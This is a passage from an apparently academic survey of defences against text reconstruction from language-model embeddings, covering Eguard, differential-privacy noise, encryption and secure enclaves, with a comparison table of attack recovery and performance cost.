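Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, used a similar idea for stored sentence embeddings. Their defence, Eguard, passes each embedding $e$ through a 24-layer transformer to get a protected embedding $e'$. The aim is to minimise

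$$\alpha\, I(x; e') - I(e'; y)$$

where $x$ is the text, $y$ is the correct output of a task such as sentiment classification, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. (The published formula has the signs reversed, contrary to the stated aim.) Because text is discrete and the embedding is not, they first encode the text as a vector with an autoencoder and estimate the mutual information from that.

The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, trained to reconstruct text from its embedding. Across embeddings from T5, RoBERTa, MPNet and Llama-2 and four kinds of text, its token F1 was between 82 and 99 out of 100 without a defence and between 3 and 6 with Eguard. Eguard lowered task results by at most 2.3 points. Two defences based on differential privacy let the attacker recover more text and lowered task results further. With one of them, DP-Forward, the attacker's F1 was 9 on T5 embeddings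 of the sentiment texts, and sentiment accuracy fell from 94.3% to 60.7%.

Liu and colleagues ran adaptive tests on the sentiment texts. An inverter retrained on protected embeddings reached an F1 of about 6. Another attacker trained a BERT model to undo the protection and recovered fewer than 8% of the tokens.

These scores are suspiciously low. An inverter that learns nothing from the vector can match some tokens by writing common words, and the *Rep2Text* inverter trained on unrelated pairs had a token F1 of about 9. A retrained attacker that scores 6 may not have trained properly, in which case its low score is weak evidence about what the embedding contains.

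The task results also suggest that the protected embeddings retain much of the text's content. A T5 decoder wrote summaries from them with a ROUGE score of 38.3, compared with 39.6 from unprotected embeddings and about 19 under the two differential-privacy defences. An attacker could train such a summariser too. Searches using the protected embeddings still found the most similar question in a collection over 96% of the time. Someone with access to Eguard could therefore embed guesses at the text and compare them with a stolen embedding, as vec2text does, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this attack.

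Eguard made training 1.6 to 3.4 times slower per batch, and every new embedding also has to pass through the extra network. It worked less well on embedding models it wasn't trained on. In split inference, the server's remaining layers need vectors in the original format, so Eguard would require the next-token training that Noorbakhsh and colleagues use for their adapters.

### Encryption and secure hardware

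Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted vectors without decrypting them, which avoids the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. However, Dong and colleagues consider the current overhead unacceptable. Noorbakhsh and colleagues cite a figure of 14 minutes per token for cryptographic inference on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

Dong and colleagues recommend confidential computing as a defence operators can adopt now. Recent AMD processors and Nvidia's H100 chips can run a model inside an enclave, a protected area that the machine's operator can't inspect, though the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Running a large model entirely in an enclave is slow. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* cites SecureInfer, which runs only the sensitive operations in an enclave and sends the linear operations to ordinary graphics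 chips. Its throughput was 3.7 times that of running everything in the enclave.

### Protection and cost compared

The table lists each defence at a setting discussed above. The rows come from different models and texts, so they can't be used to rank the defences. For sparsification, noise and PriPert in split inference, the performance loss is the drop in GPT-4o's rating from the weakest setting. That drop was measured on Qwen3-0.6B, while the recovery scores come from Qwen3-8B.

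| Defence | Attack | Trained on defended vectors? | Recovery, without and with defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | T5 inverter | Not reported | F1 88.8 → 88.6 | MMLU 0.65 → 0.62 |
| Dropout, $p \ge 0.7$ | T5 inverter | Not reported | Similarity 97 → above 70 | MMLU close to guessing |
| Noise on input embeddings, 0.01 | T5 inverter | Not reported | Almost unchanged | MMLU 0.65 → below 0.4 |
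| Laplace noise, $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$ | T5 inverter | Not reported | Almost unchanged | Mild fall in MMLU |
| Half of the numbers zeroed by size | Classifier | Not reported | 43.1 → 18.6 | Rating 3.13 → 2.36 |
| Half of the numbers zeroed by size | Fan and colleagues' search | No training needed | 99.5 → 96.6 | Rating 3.13 → 2.36 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | SipIt | No training needed | 99.7 → 90.6 | Rating 3.16 → 2.64 |
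| PriPert, half zeroed | Search aided by a language model | No training needed | 98.5 → 46.1 | Rating 3.22 → 2.92, and 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| Laplace noise, 0.1, legal cases | Classifier | Yes | 94.7 → 85.8 | Perplexity 10.0 → 17.4 |
| Adapters, legal cases | Classifier | Yes | 96.7 → 53.8 | Perplexity 7.8 → 11.9, and 6 to 8% more time |
| Eguard, sentiment texts | GPT-2 inverter | Yes | F1 93.9 → about 6 | At most 0.5 points of accuracy, and slower training |
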